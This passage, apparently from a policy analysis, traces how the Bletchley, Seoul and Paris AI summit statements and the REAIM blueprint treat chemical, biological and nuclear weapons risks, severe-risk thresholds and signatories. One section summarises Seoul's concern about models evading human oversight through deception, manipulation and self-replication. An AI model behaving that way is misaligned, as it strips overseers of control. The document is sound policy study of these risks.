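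The resolution also leaves unclear whether states must control AI models at all. It requires states to control "related materials", which include technology only if international arrangements or national control lists already cover it. A government could therefore bring a frontier model under this duty by adding it to its national control list, but the ministers did not ask any government to do so.

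### Why nuclear and radiological weapons are missing

The ministers cited Resolution 1540 but left out nuclear weapons, which the Security Council named first throughout the resolution. They also left out radiological weapons, which the resolution itself does not name, although its preamble refers to the security of radioactive sources.

Earlier texts on AI differed in which weapons they covered. The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct and Biden's order covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Sunak's speech and the Bletchley roundtable on misuse mentioned only chemical and biological ones. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments by American companies from July of that year, has "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" and omits nuclear ones, as did the British report on generative AI. The ministers'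 list contains the two kinds that all these texts share. Negotiators may well have chosen them because nobody would dispute them, but the list could also reflect a judgement about which dangers were most serious.

Governments did agree wording on AI and nuclear weapons at another Seoul summit that year, the second on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which South Korea hosted on 9 and 10 September 2024. The first REAIM summit was held in The Hague in 2023. The United Kingdom, South Korea's partner at the May summit, was again a co-host, with the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. The September summit produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", published in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024).

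Paragraph 5 of the blueprint stresses the need to prevent AI from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction to "state and non-state actors including terrorist groups". It also addresses the danger that AI might weaken human control over existing nuclear weapons, calling for "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends the principle beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis on which leaders would base it. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024), both points were among the details that the 2024 document added. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, considered human control over the use of nuclear weapons one of the blueprint's three most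 important points.

The blueprint covers more kinds of weapon than paragraph 1.3 and adds states to the list of actors. Its phrase "need to prevent" is also firmer than the paragraph's "recognize". But it is much vaguer about AI. It does not describe what kind of help would count as contributing to proliferation, and it has no equivalent of the capabilities and thresholds that the ministers discussed in May.

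Support for the blueprint was also incomplete. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that about 60 countries backed it, while about 30 that had sent a government representative did not. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP story, reported that the Chinese embassy in Seoul had not responded to a request for comment. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, India and Israel also attended without signing, though both had accepted the ministers' text in May.

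The ministers may have omitted nuclear weapons in May because military AI, and therefore nuclear weapons, was left to the September meeting. The two governments that ran the May summit were involved in both meetings, and the AI summits avoided military uses. This is a good explanation for why the ministers did not mention nuclear command and control. It does not explain why they left out nuclear terrorism, which is unrelated to how armed forces use AI and would fit in a sentence about non-state actors. The organisers also did not fully separate the subjects, since the blueprint's phrase about weapons of mass destruction includes chemical and biological ones.

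The omission of nuclear weapons may have had a diplomatic reason, but the evidence is weak. India and Israel do not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and might have been wary of a new text that mentioned nuclear weapons. Their absence from the blueprint fits this explanation, but the blueprint covers military AI in general, and they could have had many other objections to it. A sentence about non-state actors would not have concerned either country's own arsenal, and Resolution 1540 already binds both. India has also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against terrorists' acquiring weapons of mass destruction nearly every year since 2002, so there is little reason to think it would have resisted similar language in Seoul.

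A simpler explanation, which also fits the Bletchley text, is that a model cannot supply the fissile material for a nuclear weapon. Radiological weapons are simple in concept, so a model has less to add, and most specialists expect them to cause contamination and panic more than mass deaths. A drafter looking for examples of severe risk could leave out both kinds of weapon for these reasons. The American companies' commitments show that not everyone agreed about radiological risks.

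Testing may also have played a part. Paragraph 1.3 is about defining and measuring capabilities, and in paragraph 1.6 the ministers planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate". Much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret. Biden's order had told the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, to develop tools for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The department can test a model for nuclear knowledge, but it could hardly share the questions and answers with 26 other governments. Some biological and chemical information is also too sensitive to share, but more of the underlying science is public.

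The last two explanations fit the paragraph's subject better than the first two, but no public record of the drafting confirms any of them. The ministers did not present their examples as a complete list, so a government could still have proposed a nuclear threshold later.

### Severe risks and thresholds

Paragraph 1.3 gives an example of a severe risk, and the surrounding paragraphs indicate what governments might do about such risks. In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognised three roles for themselves:

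- They would establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI that is "commercially or publicly available" in their countries. This leaves out a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.
- They would promote "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks.
- They would help to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations.

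The same paragraph lists factors that assessors may consider, including a model's capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable misuses, the number of people it reaches and its developer's safeguards. Considering safeguards is consistent with the phrase "without appropriate mitigations" if assessment has two steps. Testers first find out what the model can do without safeguards, to see whether it needs them. They then test whether the safeguards work, including against people who try to break them. The ministers did not set out these steps, but their wording makes little sense otherwise.

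Paragraph 1.4 gives the second example of a severe risk, a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" through circumventing safeguards, manipulation and deception, or replicating and adapting itself without human permission. The weapons sentence does not use the word "propensity", which means a tendency to behave in a certain way. In the weapons case, a person supplies the intention, so testers only need to know what the model can do. When the model itself is the source of the danger, they also need to know what it tends to do without being asked.

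The ministers ranked the two dangers equally, although the second, loss of control, was more disputed. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published by the UK government shortly before the summit, said experts broadly agreed that the systems then known posed no significant risk of loss of control. They disagreed about the future, with some considering such scenarios implausible and others likely. This probably explains why the ministers called for "further empirical data" in paragraph 1.4 but not in paragraph 1.3. The disagreement also makes the equal ranking more striking. The Bletchley negotiators had reduced loss of control to "unintended issues of control", but six months later ministers were willing to mention deception and self-replication.

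Paragraph W3, near the end of the statement, sets out the plan for further work. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society would identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Countries could agree on which capabilities matter, such as helping someone to acquire a biological weapon, but still disagree on the threshold, meaning how much of that capability is too much.

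Ministers said that they "plan to collaborate" on this, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which was less than nine months away. Even if they had met that deadline, governments would have had only proposals to consider, not agreed thresholds. W3 does not mention weapons either. It covers them only through paragraph 1.3, which gives them as an example of what "severe" means.

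Others described the plan in stronger terms. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the countries would "set red lines on AI risk", though it also found that the statement "lacked specificity". A red line is a limit with a consequence for crossing it, but the ministers specified none. Sixteen companies had gone further the day before in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. They promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently.

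### A test case under both texts

Suppose a government institute tests a new general-purpose model before release. The testers switch off its safeguards and ask two groups of volunteers without scientific training to plan, on paper, how they would obtain a dangerous biological agent. One group uses the model and the internet, and the other uses only the internet. Experts mark the plans without knowing who wrote them. They find the first group's plans clearly better, but incomplete.

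The finding falls easily under the Bletchley sentence, because it concerns the intentional misuse of a frontier model in biotechnology and the sentence sets no minimum for how much help the model must give. A government could cite the finding as evidence of a risk that especially concerned 28 countries and the EU, and as a reason to study the subject with other governments, which is most of what the Bletchley agenda provides for.

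The Seoul sentence has more conditions to check, and together they point towards inclusion. The model is a frontier model, and the volunteers stand in for a non-state actor. Planning to obtain an agent is a step towards acquisition, and an incomplete plan is enough because the wording is "in advancing". An agent in a tube is not yet a weapon in the everyday sense, but the biological convention bans agents held without a peaceful purpose as well as finished devices.

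Governments could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully". One could argue that the better plans show a real gain, since novices often fail because they do not know where to start. Another could reply that a plan on paper shows little about whether a group would succeed, and that obtaining an agent is only one of many obstacles. Both readings would fit the agreed wording. Even if the governments agreed that the help was meaningful, they would still have to decide whether the risk was severe, and the ministers had left that to thresholds that did not yet exist.

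Small changes to the case separate the two texts further:

| Change to the case | Bletchley sentence | Seoul weapons sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is chemical | Not a named field, though the list is open | Covered, if the help is meaningful |
| The material is nuclear | Not a named field, though the list is open | Not covered |
| The model's user is a state weapons programme | Covered, if this counts as misuse | Not covered |
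| Both groups write equally good plans | Arguably covered, but with little cause for concern | Not covered |
| The released model refuses such requests | Covered | Covered, because the test is "without appropriate mitigations" |
| An AI system running a laboratory makes a dangerous organism by mistake | Covered, as an issue of control | Not covered; paragraph 1.4 applies only if the system evaded oversight |

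The Seoul sentence is clearer than the Bletchley one and adds chemical weapons, but it covers fewer of these cases because it leaves out state programmes and accidents. In the original case, the institute could use the Bletchley Declaration to ask other governments to share its concern. With the Seoul statement, it could also ask them how much help is too much, and remind them that they had planned to have proposals on that question before the French summit.

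## Seoul, May 2024: who agreed to the weapons wording and who did not

Twenty-seven countries, one fewer than at Bletchley, and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, including its sentence on chemical and biological weapons. Twenty-five of the countries had already agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and the other two were Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not agree to the Seoul statement. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, after accepting the more explicit Seoul wording.

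### Brazil, Ireland and the newcomers

A country missing from the list did not necessarily object to anything. In late April, Brazil was still considering its invitation and mentioned a clash with a G20 event it was hosting, according to *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (Reuters, in Daily Sabah, 2024). That could explain why Brazil stayed away from Seoul, but it doesn't fully explain why Brazil did not agree to the statement. Governments could apparently agree without sending anyone, since the Netherlands is on the list even though its government told Reuters that it would not attend.

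*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions and separately lists the countries that adopted the statement. Nine of the adopters are not among the main participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The ministry may have left out smaller delegations, but some of the nine probably adopted the statement without attending.

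Ireland seems to have been absent for practical reasons. Its digital minister, Dara Calleary, was answering questions in parliament the morning after the ministers met, according to a diary published by Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2024), so he probably did not travel to Seoul. Ireland also belongs to the EU, which itself agreed to the statement after the member governments had approved it. Neither Ireland nor Brazil appears to have publicly explained why it did not join the statement separately. Both belong to the conventions against chemical and biological weapons.

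### China attended but did not agree

Of the 19 main participants Japan listed, China was the only government that did not adopt the statement. The hosts did not invite China to the leaders' virtual session on 21 May, but shortly before the summit Beijing confirmed that it would send an official to the ministers' session on 22 May (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*).

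The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* quoted a South Korean official who said the hosts had discussed invitations to the leaders' session "mainly among those who attended last year's summit". China had attended Bletchley, so the official presumably meant the smaller meeting on its second day, which did not include China. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* also found that the hosts had followed the Bletchley invitation list. China's exclusion from the leaders' session was therefore not new, and a similar exclusion had not stopped it from agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration.

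The UK government said in its closing press release that China had taken part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but left it off the list of signatories without explanation. Landi (2024) also reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China had joined the talks but not signed, and gave no reason. No public explanation from Beijing has been found, although one may exist in Chinese-language sources or diplomatic papers.

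The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, however, states that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul. The ministers' text, the British press release and the Japanese list all omit China, so the claim is almost certainly a mistake. It may come from confusion with the companies' commitments, which at least one Chinese company had signed.

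### The leaders' declaration does not mention weapons

The day before, leaders of ten countries and the EU had agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). Neither the declaration nor its annex on safety science contains the words "weapon", "chemical", "biological" or "misuse". The leaders referred only to "the broad range of risks from AI".

They referred to weapons indirectly. They promised to keep supporting the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which covers weapons, though a reader would have to look up the code to learn that. They also took note of the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

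All ten countries in the leaders' session agreed to the ministers' statement the next day, so the leaders' silence on weapons was not a refusal. The hosts seem to have divided the work between the two sessions. The leaders set out three priorities (safety, innovation and inclusivity), and the ministers wrote that they would now "focus on actionable items to implement them", so their more detailed statement was the natural place to define severe risk.

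Ministers, not leaders, agreed to the weapons paragraph. This makes no legal difference, because the leaders' and ministers' texts are both non-binding, but it matters somewhat politically. A head of government speaks for the whole government, including the foreign and defence ministries that deal with weapons treaties. The ministers in Seoul mostly dealt with technology, and some governments sent more junior people. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, and Switzerland had planned to send an ambassador. A government that later wanted to play down the paragraph could describe it as the work of a technology meeting, which would be harder if its president or prime minister had agreed to it.

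Although it ranked lower, the ministers' statement had wider support. The leaders' session was a small group of close partners, whereas India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and others also agreed to the ministers' statement. The British hosts gave the weapons wording prominence, mentioning "building biological and chemical weapons" in the first bullet point of their press release.

### When the wording was settled

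The EU's papers give the best indication of when governments fixed the text. National officials discussed the drafts on 8 May and the Commission submitted revised texts on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024). The Council's *Addition No 1 to Provisional List of 'A' Items* (2024) shows that on 15 May the member states' ambassadors approved the Commission's request to sign, and that they sent it to a meeting of ministers on 21 May as an "A" item, which ministers normally adopt without debate.

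The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record that ministers adopted every non-legislative "A" item on 21 May. The minutes do not name the Seoul request, but it was almost certainly one of those items. At the same meeting, the Council gave final approval to the EU's AI Act, a binding law that had taken three years to negotiate, compared with less than two weeks for the Seoul texts.

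Officials could still make late changes that left the EU's positions intact, and some were probably necessary, because the South Korean presidential office said on 20 May that the wording of the leaders' declaration was still being negotiated. The Commission could therefore have accepted an adjustment to the weapons sentence without asking the member states again, and perhaps even a new sentence, since the EU had no known position against one. But a new category of danger is a large addition for the last week of a negotiation, so the sentence was more likely already in the text by 13 May.

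The title of the ministers' statement changed after the 13 May draft, which the Austrian Parliament's register lists as "Ministerial Joint Statement by countries attending the Ministers' session". The final title does not mention attendance, although the leaders' declaration kept a similar phrase in its title. China attended the session but was not listed as a signatory, so the old title would have been misleading. The drafters may have changed it for that reason, which would suggest that on 13 May they still hoped every country at the session would agree. But they may instead have changed it because some signatories did not attend, or because they wanted a title that described the statement's subject.

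### Did China's absence make the sharper words possible?

The two main changes between Bletchley and Seoul may be connected. China agreed to the Bletchley text, which mentioned only biotechnology, but not to the Seoul text, which mentioned weapons. In 2025 it agreed to the Paris statement, which did not mention weapons. China acted similarly on military AI. It endorsed a general "call to action" at the REAIM summit in The Hague in 2023, but not the more specific blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, which has a paragraph on weapons of mass destruction.

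This pattern has two possible explanations. The drafters may have felt free to write more plainly because they knew China would not sign. Or they may have written the text they wanted, and China then declined to sign because of the wording or something else in the statement. The draft title fits the second explanation slightly better, but it is weak evidence.

There is little reason to think that China disliked the weapons sentence, though both accounts assume it did. China belongs to both conventions the ministers cited, and it voted for Security Council Resolution 1540. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for cooperation to stop terrorists from misusing AI. Four months after the Seoul summit, a Chinese standards body issued the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which the newsletter AI Safety in China described as having "substantial treatment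 of frontier AI risks". The framework includes the danger that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is more kinds of weapon than the ministers covered.

Other parts of the statement would have been harder for China to accept:

- In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognised a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries. At Bletchley, governments had described testing mainly as a responsibility of developers. A Chinese minister might not have wanted to encourage outsiders to examine Chinese models while the United States was restricting chip sales to China.
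- In paragraph 1.6 they gave AI safety institutes a "unique role" and planned to share evaluation datasets. The ten countries in the leaders' session had just agreed to build a network of such institutes, and China was not part of it.
- In paragraph 1.3, directly after the weapons sentence, they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with "international human rights law". China had accepted several mentions of human rights at Bletchley, but not a reference to the law on the subject.
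- In the preamble they presented their work as a way to implement priorities discussed "on day 1 of the AI Seoul Summit". China had not been there on day 1, so it would have been endorsing the follow-up to a meeting that had excluded it.

Nobody has shown that any of these passages kept China from agreeing to the statement, and its reason may have been unrelated to the text. But each passage is at least as plausible an obstacle as the sentence on chemical and biological weapons.

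The evidence does not support the claim that ministers could mention weapons only because China did not sign. If China's presence had kept weapons out of the Bletchley text, the easiest place to mention them would have been the leaders' declaration, which ten friendly governments and the EU agreed without China. That declaration does not mention them. The wording appeared instead in the ministers' text, which was agreed by a larger and more varied group that included several countries that often disagree with the West about technology and security. China's absence may still have made the negotiations easier in general, as the absence of any major power with its own views would.

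### "In accordance with each state's obligations"

The ministers attached this phrase to a list that included the two weapons conventions, Resolution 1540 and international human rights law. The table shows each signatory's position in May 2024, with China for comparison. The last column covers the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties.

| | Chemical convention | Biological convention | Resolution 1540 | Civil and political rights covenant |
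|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | Not a member | Bound | Member |
| Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Members | Members | Bound | Not members |
| The other 23 countries | Members | Members | Bound | Members |
| European Union | Open only to states | Open only to states | Not a UN member; all its member states are bound | Open only to states |
| China (did not agree) | Member | Member | Bound | Signed, not ratified |

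Every other country on the list had therefore joined both weapons conventions, while Israel had joined neither. Without the added phrase, Israel would have affirmed the importance of acting consistently with two treaties it had chosen not to join. That would not have made it a member, but other governments could have quoted the sentence to press it to join or to argue that it accepted the same rules as everyone else.

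With the phrase, each country measures itself only against its own duties. For Kenya or Japan, these include everything in both conventions. Of the three weapons instruments, only Resolution 1540 bound Israel fully. Israel had signed but not ratified the chemical convention, so under general treaty law it was also expected not to defeat that convention's purpose.

The phrase may have been added because of human rights law just as easily as for Israel's benefit, which is only an inference from its effect. It comes straight after the words "international human rights law", and three signatories, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were outside the covenant. Any of them would have had as much reason to ask for it as Israel, the one signatory outside the weapons conventions. It would also have suited China, if the drafters still hoped for its agreement. Or nobody may have asked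 for it, since government lawyers often add such phrases by habit.

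## Paris, February 2025: a text without weapons, misuse or frontier AI

Twenty-one of the 27 countries that accepted the Seoul ministers' sentence on chemical and biological weapons also signed the Paris statement less than nine months later. That statement's six paragraphs cover subjects from energy use to the job market but do not mention weapons.

### A word search

The table shows how often certain words occur in the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit and the final statement of the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris.

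| Word | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weapons" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "chemical" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "biological" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "biotechnology" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "nuclear" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "misuse" or "misuses" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| "severe" | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A search for single words can miss a paraphrase, but the Paris statement also does not refer to attacks, terrorists, malicious actors or harm. The nearest phrase is "safe, secure and trustworthy", which appears twice in lists of qualities that AI should have. The word "risks" appears once.

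The Paris statement also drops the term "frontier". The Bletchley and Seoul declarations had linked the gravest risks to frontier models, but the Paris statement treats AI as a single technology, so it has no category of system to which it could tie severe risks of any kind.

### What governments wrote about safety

The fifth paragraph is devoted to safety and is three sentences long. In its first sentence, governments said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Technology companies use that phrase for keeping harmful content and abusive users off their platforms. The governments may have meant it that way, because the only risk they went on to name was to "information integrity", the reliability of information that reaches the public.

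In the second sentence, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". In the third, they promised to "keep addressing" the risks to information integrity and to continue working on transparency.

At Bletchley, governments listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation together. Of the three, the Paris text addresses only disinformation, and in little detail. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the mention of information integrity but warned that governments had not committed to concrete measures.

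Safety also appears in the fourth paragraph, as the first item in a long list of subjects for "global reflection" that ends with intellectual property. The list includes respect for "international laws including humanitarian law and human rights law". The Paris statement retains the Seoul ministers' reference to human rights law, omits their references to the three weapons instruments, and adds humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Humanitarian law prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, so this is the closest the statement comes to addressing weapons of mass destruction.

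### Reaffirming, noting and omitting

Governments that reaffirm an earlier commitment repeat it as their own and keep it current. Noting it stops short of endorsing it, and omitting it leaves its status unchanged.

In paragraph 4 of the Paris statement, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, both of which come from the Global Digital Compact, a text adopted by the UN General Assembly. In paragraph 5, they only noted the summits' voluntary commitments. They omitted the ministers' concern about weapons.

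The phrase "voluntary commitments" most naturally means the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul, since the governments' own texts were a declaration and a statement. The Seoul leaders also "note" the companies' commitments in the Australian government's copy of their declaration, so the Paris governments did not retreat from the leaders' wording. On this reading, though, the Paris governments did not note the ministers' paragraph on weapons. They did not commend it either, because their praise was for the summits' role in cooperation and not for the content of the texts.

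The AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) gives even fainter praise than the English text, using "soulignons" ("we stress") where the English has "we commend". The French document is a translation from English, so the difference is probably the translator's choice.

The 27 countries and the EU that agreed to the Seoul sentence have not withdrawn it, and any of them can still cite it, even though the Paris text omits it. But it gained no new supporters in Paris. Of the 58 countries that signed there, 21 had accepted the sentence themselves and another 22 belonged to the EU, which had accepted it for the Union. The remaining 15, including Brazil, China and South Africa, would have been endorsing the sentence for the first time if the Paris text had reaffirmed it.

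The Paris text still has an indirect link to weapons, as the Seoul leaders' declaration did. In paragraph 3, governments acknowledged the work of the G7, "including the Hiroshima AI Process", which produced the code of conduct that covers weapons.

### From the French plan to the final text

France described its plans in a paper of 26 November 2024, which forms the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024). The paper lists "malicious use" among "legitimate risks and concerns", along with misinformation, bias and the digital divide. The phrase "malicious use" does not appear in the summit statement. The results France hoped for included open-source tools against cyberattacks and disinformation, but none concerned weapons.

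At least one early draft of the statement had more on safety than the final text. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, quoted a version in which governments committed themselves to "clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments. He also reported that a reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes had been cut. He did not date the draft, but both changes were made by 30 January, because the leaked draft of that date already has the weaker verb "note" and does not mention the network. The early draft may have mentioned weapons too, although a deleted reference to them would have been Hersey's best example of lost safety content.

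EU officials held the last of their three January discussions on the 31st. The agenda, the Council of the European Union's *Informal VTC of the Members of the Working Party* (2025), went out on 28 January with the words "Doc to follow". The draft Transformer published is dated 30 January, so it is probably the document officials received for the meeting, or close to it. The Austrian Parliament's register shows that Austria sent written comments on 31 January, but gives only their title.

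The European Commission had revised the final version of 4 February "to reflect the feedback received from the delegations", according to the Council of the EU. The Council's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set the first deadline for the vote at noon on 6 February, a day after voting opened. The Council's notice of the result contains no written statements apart from Italy's reservation about the AI platform, so no EU government used the vote to record any regret about safety or weapons.

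On 7 February the Council secretariat circulated the text again "with a minor update in the title", so the rest should match the version that governments had just approved. The table compares the 7 February version with the leaked draft and the final text.

| Passage | Leaked draft, 30 January | Council of the EU version, 7 February | Final text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
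| Limit to civil uses | None in the published copy | In a footnote | In a footnote |
| Founders of the AI platform | Not named | Not named | Nine countries, in a footnote |
| Work on AI governance elsewhere | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" | "We have worked towards a mapping" | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" |
| Dialogues on governance | No footnote | No footnote | Footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society |
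| Paragraph 5, on safety | Same wording | Same wording | Same wording |
| Weapons, misuse, frontier AI | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Weapons were thus missing from the text at least 11 days before the summit opened, so their omission was not a concession that anyone won in Paris.

EU governments approved a version of the governance sentence that referred to a "mapping", but the summit adopted the wording of the older draft. Either the French hosts restored that wording after 7 February, or they were circulating more than one version. If they restored it, small changes to the text were still possible in its last days, and nobody used that chance to add to the paragraph on safety.

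The organisers released the statement on 11 February. The French presidency's first English version lists 73 signatories, including the AI company Hugging Face and several campaign groups, and names Estonia twice. The French translation and the Canadian government's copy list only public bodies: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) gave the same total on the day of the release.

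### The footnote on civil uses

The footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits", although neither earlier text contains such a limit. In both, the word "civil" appears only in "civil society", and the word "military" does not appear.

The nearest wording at Seoul is "commercially or publicly available", which the ministers used when they described their role in managing the risks of frontier AI. It would exclude a system that a defence ministry builds for itself, but not a commercial model that an army buys. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* had likewise defined the scope of the Bletchley summit by "certain types of AI systems" and their risks, not by whether the user was civilian.

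The word "approach" must therefore refer to what the earlier summits did in practice. The footnote is fair on that point, since both summits left military AI aside. Before Bletchley, the Labour MP Darren Jones predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023) that military matters would be "off the agenda" if China came. This was his own expectation, and no public document shows that the hosts made such a rule. The Paris text states a limit that earlier hosts seem to have observed without writing it down.

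The footnote first appears in the 7 February version. Transformer's copy of the 30 January draft does not have it, but it may have been in the draft itself, since web pages often omit footnotes. The Canadian government's copy of the final text, for example, lacks all three footnotes. The footnote may also have been added in the 4 February revision, which took account of comments from EU governments.

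It also isn't obvious what the secretariat changed in the "minor update in the title", because the words of the title are the same in the leaked draft, the voting papers of 5 February and the version of 7 February. The update may have been the footnote attached to the title's first word, "Statement". If so, EU governments voted on a text without the footnote. The version of 4 February would settle the question.

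No public document explains why anyone wanted the footnote. The mention of humanitarian law may have prompted it, because that law governs armed conflict and citing it could suggest that the statement covered military AI. France had also planned to discuss military uses separately. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes another Paris statement that called for limits on fully autonomous military systems and for human oversight in warfare.

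The footnote on military use does not explain why the Paris text leaves out weapons. A terrorist who uses a commercial chatbot to help make a pathogen is not making military use of AI in the ordinary sense. The Seoul ministers wrote about this kind of case, and the footnote cites Seoul as an example of the approach that Paris followed. The Paris text could have repeated the ministers' sentence word for word and kept the same footnote.

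### What became of the threshold proposals

Ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the French summit, but the governments do not appear to have published any. The final Paris statement does not contain the word "threshold", explain the delay or set a new date.

The subject had disappeared well before February. France's November 2024 paper listed three possible main results: a platform for open and inclusive AI, work on sustainability, and clearer global governance. Neither these nor the smaller projects included thresholds, although France had agreed to the ministers' statement that May.

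Officials may have exchanged ideas in private, since the UK government had described the aim as proposals "for discussion ahead of" the summit. But there is no sign of any such proposals in the French plan or in any published draft.

The ministers had also looked forward to the final version of the international scientific report on AI safety before Paris, and it arrived on time. A government had commissioned the report and it had a named chair, Yoshua Bengio, whereas the ministers gave nobody in particular the job of drafting thresholds, which may partly explain the different outcomes. The Paris governments did not mention the report either, and the scientific panel in paragraph 4 is a separate UN body. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* called it telling that the declaration contained "no substantial commitments to AI safety" despite the report's publication.

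Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had also promised to publish their safety frameworks, with their own thresholds, in time for the Paris summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security institute, says the summit programme "excluded follow-up" from these companies. The sentence about monitoring in the early draft would at least have committed governments to check whether the companies had kept their promise. Without it, the official text covered neither the governments' thresholds nor the companies'.

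### Reactions to the leaked draft

Transformer published the draft in the week before the summit, with comments from several specialists. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, said it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and offered nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems. Testing is the part of the Seoul statement most closely tied to weapons, because ministers there had discussed measuring what a model could help someone do.

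Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul, and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". His main worry was superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. In the AFP report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute also complained that the draft did not mention threats to humanity's survival. On the first day of the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

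None of these critics mentioned chemical or biological weapons in the remarks the press quoted. Transformer compared the draft with Bletchley's sentence on misuse and Seoul's plan for thresholds, but did not quote the ministers' sentence on weapons. That sentence was the most specific wording governments had agreed on the subject, and its omission from the Paris text drew almost no comment.

The French government did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. The article cited an earlier remark by Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, who had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", though not in reply to the criticism of the draft.

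Some readers thought the change of emphasis was right. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* criticised the summit in its title, but called the final text "a welcome shift away from the 'AI safety' rhetoric" of earlier meetings. It associated that rhetoric with existential threats, and approved of the text's attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and work. That argument concerns fears about human extinction, and does not obviously apply to the Seoul sentence on weapons.

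## Paris, February 2025: explanations for the silence

No government appears to have explained publicly why the Paris statement omits chemical and biological weapons. Officials and commentators explained the summit's general move away from "AI safety", and some of their reasons apply to this omission better than others.

### What Anne Bouverot meant by "science fiction"

President Macron's office offered Bouverot the post of summit envoy in early 2024, when she was finishing a report as co-chair of France's AI commission. In that report, the commission called existential risks from powerful AI hypothetical, as the Carnegie Endowment noted a few months later.

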